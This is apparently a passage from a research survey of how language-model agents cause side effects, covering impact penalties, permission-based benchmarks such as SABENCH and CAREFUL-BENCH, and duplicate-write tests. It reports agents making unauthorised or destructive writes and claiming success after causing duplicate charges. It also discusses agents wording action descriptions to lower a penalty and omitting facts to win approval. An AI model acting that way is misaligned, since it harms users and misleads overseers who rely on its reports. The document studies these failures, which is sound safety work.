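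An evaluator that reads the transcript can consider whether the owner agreed to a deletion, which a value function defined on the files alone cannot do. It also does not need to have learned from earlier deletions.

However, the evaluator judges a *description* of the action. Suppose it scores how acceptable an action is from 0 to 1 and gives doing nothing 0.9. It might give "delete volume 4417" a score of 0.8, for a penalty of 0.1. If the description adds that the volume holds the customer database, the score might fall to 0.1 and the penalty rise to 0.8, even though the action and the damage are the same. More evaluators would not help if they all read the shorter description, because they would all lack the same information. An agent that writes its own descriptions could also lower the penalty by choosing its words, so the designer would do better to build them from the tool call and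 from independent checks of what the call will affect.

Giving the evaluator better information does not fix a badly chosen no-op. In the half-finished migration, an evaluator with good information might score finishing at 0.9 and stopping silently at 0.2. If stopping is the no-op and the penalty counts gains as well as losses, finishing gets a penalty of 0.7 and stopping gets none. An evaluator without information about the 600 customers might score both at 0.8, so finishing would get no penalty. In this case, better information makes the agent more likely to abandon the job.

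AUP penalises gains to discourage an agent from acquiring power, but a designer can address that concern with a separate evaluator. One evaluator could score how well the customers fare, and the agent would be penalised only if that score fell below the no-op's. Another could score how much access the agent has, and the agent would be penalised only if that score rose. Finishing the migration would then incur no penalty unless the agent also gained new access.

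## Tests of language-model agents for side effects

An impact penalty depends on how much an agent changes the world, but most recent tests of language-model agents for side effects measure whether the user permitted each change. If a user asks an assistant to forward one email and it forwards two, forwarding the second counts as a side effect, however little it matters. Moving 1,000 customer accounts to a new database does not count as one if the user asked for it.

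A list of permitted changes solves a problem from the kitchen example, where β could separate the eggs from the vase only indirectly. The evaluator can put the eggs on the list and leave the vase off. It also doesn't need a baseline, because it checks the agent's changes against the list rather than against what would otherwise have happened. But someone has to write a list for every task, which is practical only if the task is narrow.

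These tests usually score the trace of the agent's actions as well as the final state, because different actions can lead to the same result. An agent that cancels the wrong meeting and then restores it has made two unauthorised changes, even though the calendar looks the same as before.

### An earlier comparison in text games

MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 set of labelled text adventures, scores agents on the harm they do rather than on whether their actions were permitted. Agents collect points by choosing among written options, and the labels record harms such as deception, injury and the pursuit of power. The benchmark compares each agent with one that chooses at random, and a reinforcement learning agent trained to collect points did more harm than this baseline. Language-model agents did less harm when instructed to behave morally, but they usually earned fewer points.

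Although both kinds of agent played the same games, the difference between them may have causes other than how they represent the world. The reinforcement learning agent had practised the games for points, while the language models followed written instructions and drew on general knowledge from their earlier training. To isolate the effect of representation, researchers would have to give two agents the same goal and training, and vary only what they encode about the people in the story.

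### OpenAI's guidance on side effects

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, addresses both whether a side effect is permitted and how large it is. Before a long task, the model and the user should share an understanding of which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when the model must stop and ask. The model may not go beyond this scope, even if doing so seems to be in the user's interest. Within the scope, it should still keep side effects small, especially irreversible ones.

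Side effects can include buying tickets, sending emails, deleting files, gaining access to more systems and delegating work to another agent. Even generating tokens can count, since it uses the user's time and money.

In one example, a user asks the model to delete promotional emails from the last six months. The recommended response is to suggest archiving them instead, so that the user can recover any emails the model removes by mistake. The user has already permitted the deletion, so a test based only on permission would not require this caution.

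OpenAI also prefers changes that the model itself can easily reverse to changes the user would have to reverse. On this criterion alone, the robot that left the filing-cabinet key on a high shelf would do well, because it can take the key down again. A separate instruction to disrupt users and other people as little as possible would count against the robot.

Before an irreversible step, the model should prepare in case its plan fails or someone stops it partway, for instance by making a backup or doing a trial run. This would help with the half-finished migration, where stopping was itself harmful. The model should also treat side effects as real even when it suspects it is in a test. Otherwise, its behaviour in tests would be poor evidence of what it does elsewhere.

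OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, dated 29 October 2026, reorganised the guidance around five values, including harm minimisation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), harm minimisation means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Armstrong and Levinstein also limited their penalty to foreseeable effects.

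The revision adds guidance on using conversations, memories and other context to work out what people intend. A model may therefore infer that a user would allow something they never mentioned. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

### SABENCH

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduced SABENCH, a set of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. All the requests are harmless. For each task, the researchers specified a starting state, the writes (changes to the state) that the user has authorised, and the conditions for success. A program extracts every successful write from the agent's trace τ and calculates the *collateral damage*:

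CD(τ) = *W*(τ) \ (*A*_explicit ∪ *A*_implicit)

*W*(τ) is the set of writes the agent made, and the backslash means "leaving out". *A*_explicit contains the writes that the request authorises. *A*_implicit contains only one kind of bookkeeping write, marking a message as read when the agent has also replied to it, forwarded it or otherwise handled it.

In one test, a user asked the agent to reply to a client's complaint about a software fault. Four of the 11 models sent the reply and then commented on an internal ticket about the same fault. The comment was collateral damage because the user had authorised only the reply.

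The program describes each write by its tool, action, target and changed fields, and by whether it reaches anyone outside the workspace. This is another coarse-graining, because two replies to the same message count as the same write whatever they contain. An authorised reply that revealed a trade secret would therefore not count as collateral damage.

Each task contains one of four traps:

- The request is ambiguous, such as "Forward Alice's Q3 Plan email" when Alice has sent two with that subject.
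- The right target has a look-alike, such as an older request for the same document.
- The change could spread to other people, such as outside guests at a meeting.
- A related record tempts the agent to do more than the user asked, as with the ticket.

On ambiguous tasks, the agent should ask a question first, so any write before that counts as damage.

#### How often agents did damage

Each model attempted each task once, for a total of 2,211 runs. The table shows how many runs included collateral damage. The figures for failed runs can be calculated from the others.

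| Tasks | All runs | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 192 of 495 (38.8%) | 192 of 495 (38.8%) | no such runs |
| Unambiguous | 145 of 1,716 (8.4%) | 60 of 1,477 (4.1%) | 85 of 239 (36%) |
| All | 337 of 2,211 (15.2%) | 252 of 1,972 (12.8%) | 85 of 239 (36%) |

The 12.8% figure overstates how often successful runs include damage. Ambiguous tasks have no conditions for success, so the program counts every run on them as successful, including those in which the agent guessed. When the request was clear, 4.1% of successful runs included damage.

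On clear requests, damage was about nine times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. This is partly because replying to the wrong email is both a failure and an unauthorised write. A test that checked only task success would have marked 85 of the 145 damaging runs as failures, without identifying the damage, and passed the other 60.

The tested models, which predate the newest ones of late 2026, differed widely in how often they did damage. Gemini 3.1 Pro did damage in 5.5% of its runs and Qwen 3.5 Plus in 25.9%. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 each completed about 88% of tasks, but DeepSeek did damage in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. Gemini's rate may be low partly because it often asked questions. It asked an unnecessary question on 17.3% of the unambiguous tasks, more than any other model.

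#### Linked records

The researchers also varied the starting state. In some tasks the target had few links to other items, while in others it belonged to a series of meetings or an email thread, or had related records in other tools. The table shows the share of runs with damage. The last column is calculated from the published rates and task counts.

| Starting state | All tasks | Ambiguous | Unambiguous |
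|---|---|---|---|
| Target stands alone | 9.4% | 10.6% | 9.1% |
| Outside recipients within reach | 11.0% | 16.7% | 9.1% |
| Target belongs to a series or thread | 22.1% | 76.1% | 8.5% |
| Related records in several tools | 21.0% | 62.2% | 6.9% |

Overall, damage was about twice as common when records were linked. The researchers describe this as an association between groups of tasks, not a causal effect, and the last column is another reason for caution. When requests were clear, damage was no more common with linked records. The whole difference comes from ambiguous requests, and only 21 ambiguous tasks had linked records. Each template produced four or five tasks, so those 21 represent only about five distinct situations.

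#### Why missing information does not explain the failures

Every model received the full starting state as text. In Gupta and colleagues' simulated company, hidden workflows changed records that the agent couldn't see. In SABENCH, the agent could read both of Alice's emails and the ticket linked to the complaint. It was also instructed to ask a question if a request was ambiguous.

The test does not show whether an agent that forwarded one of Alice's emails overlooked the other or noticed both and guessed. The comment on the ticket is a clearer case, because the agent chose to add it as a separate action. To avoid adding it, the agent would have needed a better idea of what the request covered, which a description of the mailbox and the tickets doesn't contain. Better predictions of its actions' effects would not have prevented the comment.

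#### Disagreement about permission

Three people who had not worked on the benchmark judged 106 possible writes without seeing the program's verdicts. A majority gave a definite yes or no for 78 of the writes, and agreed with the program on 72 of those. Nearly a quarter of the individual ratings were "unsure", so it is often unclear even to people what a request covers.

In all six disagreements, the program had flagged a write that most of the judges would have allowed, which suggests that SABENCH is stricter than many users would be. Allowing any extra change to an already authorised object lowers the share of runs with damage from 15.2% to 13.3%. Counting only changes visible outside the workspace lowers it to 7.6%.

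#### Asking before acting

The researchers then tried two additional instructions on 115 of the harder tasks. The first was for agents to stop and ask before any write that would reach outsiders or change something the user had not named. The second was for agents to list all their intended writes before making any.

| Model | Instructions | Runs with damage | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | original | 18.3% | 95.7% |
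| GPT-5.4 | ask first | 5.2% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | list writes | 13.0% | 91.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | original | 25.2% | 93.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | ask first | 12.2% | 80.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | list writes | 20.0% | 87.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | original | 24.3% | 97.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | ask first | 7.0% | 84.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | list writes | 13.0% | 95.7% |

Asking first prevented more than half the damage for every model, but completion fell by 13 to 17 points, partly because nobody in the test answers the agent's questions. Listing the intended writes reduced completion less, but its effect was statistically clear only for Qwen. Such a list resembles a prediction of the agent's own actions, but writing it out did not reliably stop agents from making unauthorised writes.

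### Writes that may already have happened

SABENCH compares *sets* of writes, so sending an authorised reply twice does not count as collateral damage. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tests for this kind of repetition. An agent sends a request, such as one to charge a customer, and receives a timeout or an error that leaves it unclear whether the charge went through. If the agent tries again, it may charge the customer twice, and if it gives up, the customer may never be charged.

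The test environment simulates six services, including billing, email and software deployment. It keeps a ledger, which the agent cannot see, of everything that happened. A duplicate counts even if the agent later reverses it, because a customer who gets a refund was still charged twice. A comparison of final states could miss this, just as it misses a temporary takeover.

#### Where checking works and where it fails

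If the charge went through and only the confirmation got lost, the agent can find this out by looking up recent charges. The six strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, almost always checked, and they repeated the action in only 0.5% of such cases. Two weaker models repeated it in 18%.

Checking for a charge before retrying fails if the original request is still on its way. For example, a request to charge a customer might time out. Twenty seconds later, the agent looks for the charge, finds nothing and sends the request again. The original request arrives 90 seconds after the timeout, and the customer pays twice. The strongest models created a duplicate in 56% of these cases. They also did so in 74% of cases where the network delivered a request twice but reported an ordinary success, which gave the agent no reason to suspect a problem.

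Li proves that no policy based only on checking can avoid this without a limit on how late a request may arrive. For example, a request may have vanished, or it may be going to arrive in an hour. Until it arrives, the agent observes the same things in both cases. A policy that always completes the task within ten minutes in the first case must send the request again, so it must also resend it in the second, even though the original will still arrive. Remembering more of the history would not help, because the two histories are identical.

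The agent can still take its uncertainty into account. Suppose a missing charge does 1 unit of harm, a double charge does 5, and *p* is the probability that the original request will still arrive. The expected harm is 5*p* from sending the request again and 1 − *p* from giving up, so the agent should send it again only if *p* is below one sixth. If *p* is higher, or the agent cannot estimate it, the agent can ask a person.

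Agents were more likely to ask the simulated operator when they had no way of checking a write. The strongest models asked in 87% of cases where they could not look up the write at all, and 13% of those writes were duplicated. Among comparable writes that they could look up, 28% to 31% were duplicated. Agents therefore did worse with a partial view of the state than with none, because they trusted the partial view.

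The agents also showed no sign of taking more care when a mistake would be permanent. After an uncertain result, they repeated irreversible actions, such as sending an email, without checking in 9.6% of cases, compared with 6.3% for reversible actions. The difference could be due to chance, but an agent that weighed the size of its side effects should do this less often when the action is irreversible.

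#### Idempotency keys

An action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same result as doing it once. A service can make a charge idempotent by accepting an idempotency key, a label that the agent attaches to the request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the first result instead of charging again, so the agent can retry without knowing whether the original request went through.

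In the original environment, only two of the eleven kinds of write that needed such protection accepted a key. Li then let every one of them accept a key and described the option in the tool instructions. Four models produced duplicates in the following shares of cases:

| What happened | Keys on a few writes | Keys on every write |
|---|---|---|
| The write succeeded, but the agent saw a timeout | 9% | 4% |
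| The write succeeded, but the agent saw a server error | 21% | 6% |
| The agent saw a timeout, and the write succeeded later | 61% | 9% |
| A batch of writes stopped halfway | 25% | 0% |
| The network delivered the write twice | 74% | 7% |

Across all the faults tested, the rate fell from 28% to 4%. Agents attached a key in 98% of cases without special instruction. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off their first attempt or changed it on the second.

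Waiting worked less well than attaching keys to writes. When requests could arrive anywhere from 40 seconds to two hours late, waiting up to an hour before checking led to the right number of actions in 84% of cases, and episodes averaged about 50 simulated minutes. When a program automatically attached a key to every write, the number of actions was right in 94% of cases, and episodes averaged a minute and a half.

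That program, which Li calls a guard, also checked before repeating a write, but it could make duplicates more common where services did not accept keys. Once the guard sent GPT-6 Sol a message that it would check before any retry, the model consulted the operator less often. The model's rate of duplicates from late requests rose from 50% to 71%, because the guard could not detect requests still in transit.

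In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so a user who read only the report would have had no reason to look for the damage.

### Labels for what tools do

An idempotency key changes the tool. A cheaper measure is to label each tool with its effects, so that the agent knows which calls need care. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built a simulated office called EffectWorld, in which every tool has one of four labels:

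| Label | Meaning | Example | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | calculates something without using the state | working out the date of next Friday | skip it if the answer is already known |
| Read | looks at the state | listing emails | do not repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | makes a change that the agent can correct later | moving a meeting | read the current state first |
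| Destructive | makes a change that nobody can take back | sending an email | propose it and wait for the user's agreement |

The last two labels depend on consequences, not on how much of the stored state changes. Sending an email only adds a message to the mailbox, but the recipients may already have read it. A penalty that counted changed records would penalise sending the email about as much as saving a draft.

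#### Training on familiar and unfamiliar tools

Kovalenko and Redchych trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on example solutions that followed these rules. On new tasks with familiar tools, its success rate rose from 53% to 99%. It rose from 52% to 81% on a harder set with new kinds of task and irrelevant tools, and from 74% to 83% in a simulated online shop whose tools it had never seen.

The model's caution transferred much less well than its competence. Before training, it took 94 destructive actions without confirmation in 498 office tasks, and after a first round of training it took none. In the 547 shop tasks, the untrained model took 7 such actions, while the model from the first round took 37. A version trained on cleaner data still took 24. The model had apparently learned to request confirmation before using particular tools, such as the one for deleting a meeting, but not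 before making payments and refunds.

The model never saw the labels by default, so the researchers trained another version with the labels written into the tool descriptions. They also renamed the tools in a third of the office examples so that the habit could not depend on names. Unconfirmed destructive actions in the shop fell only from 24 to 19, a difference that could be due to chance, but the share of purchases made after a confirmation rose from 32% to 50%.

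The training did not teach the model to resolve ambiguity either. When two contacts had the same first name, no version asked which one the user meant, though the EffectWorld examples did not reward asking in such cases. In meeting-scheduling tasks, the first trained version invited the wrong person in 22 of 45 cases. SABENCH found the same weakness in much larger models.

#### Labels without training

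*CAREFUL-BENCH* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) added similar labels to the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, an established test of tool use. The original test checks the final state and whether the agent obtained the required results. An agent can delete a file and recreate it without losing points, but it fails if it stops to ask permission, because the scripted user never answers.

The researchers labelled the test's 128 functions by running each one in a simulator and comparing the state before and after. This gave 79 reads and 49 writes. The comparison could not show which functions were destructive, because the simulator leaves out many consequences. For example, contacting customer support changes nothing in the simulator, and placing an order does not reduce the account balance.

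Two people and two language models therefore judged which functions were destructive. They disagreed about some, such as the one that overwrites a file. The researchers counted a function as destructive if any of the four judged it so, which gave 24 destructive functions.

They then added the labels to the function descriptions for eight models, without telling the models to use them. None of the models' scores changed measurably. Destructive actions the user had not requested fell slightly for three models and rose for five. Seven of the eight were fairly small open models, and the other was Claude Haiku 5.5, so larger models might respond differently. An explicit instruction to use the labels might also help.

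Counting unrequested destructive actions and repeated writes as failures reversed the ranking of two models. On the basic tasks, Llama-xLAM-2-8B passed 77.0% by the official score and Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 71.5%. Under the stricter test, Llama's rate fell to 62.5% and Claude's to 69.0%. When the function they needed was missing, some models used a destructive one instead.

In a further condition where the scripted user answered questions, Claude Haiku 5.5's average score rose from 49.1% to 53.5%, mostly because it could get clarification. Models still rarely asked for permission. Of the 712 conversations that required a destructive action, no model completed more than six with every such action confirmed.

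This last result is weaker evidence of carelessness than it appears, because the users had already asked for the actions. A model that deleted a file without asking again was often doing what the user had just permitted. Unrequested actions are a better measure of whether an agent exceeds its permission, though requiring confirmation protects users who may have misjudged their own request.

### Permission against size

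An action can be acceptable when judged by permission but not when judged by size, or the reverse. In the following invented cases, size is the number of records that end up different.

| What the agent does | Unauthorised writes | Records changed |
|---|---|---|
| Asks which of Alice's emails to forward, then forwards it | 0 | 1 |
| Guesses, and forwards a confidential email by mistake | 1 | 1 |
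| Adds a useful comment to a linked ticket without being asked | 1 | 1 |
| Moves 1,000 customer accounts, as the user asked | 0 | 1,000 |
| Deletes a folder, as the user asked, and breaks 500 reports that another team built from it | 0 | 501 |

A penalty based on the size of a change doesn't work for Alice's emails. Forwarding the wrong email changes as many records as forwarding the right one, so both get the same penalty. The penalty also discourages the agent from moving the accounts. A better deviation measure could give more weight to revealing confidential information, but it would need to represent who is allowed to read what, which is already a fact about permission.

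Scoring side effects by permission gives the wrong result for the folder. Every write was authorised, so the measured collateral damage is zero, even though the other team lost 500 reports. This method also rates the useful comment and the leaked email as equally serious. SABENCH acknowledges this limit and describes its score as a measure of compliance, not harm.

A designer could combine the two by penalising only unauthorised changes and weighting each by its size. Moving the accounts would then incur no penalty, and the leak could be penalised more than the comment. But deleting the folder would still incur no penalty if the user's request is taken to authorise all the consequences of the deletion. To avoid the damage, the agent has to predict that the reports will break, recognise that the user probably did not know about them, and ask again.

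What a user's approval permits depends on what the agent asked. A user who agrees to "tidy up the old folder" has not knowingly agreed to break another team's reports, so the agent should mention them. It can do this only if it knows about the reports, and even then it could leave them out to get approval more easily. A test that compares the agent's writes with the permissions it obtained would not detect the omission.
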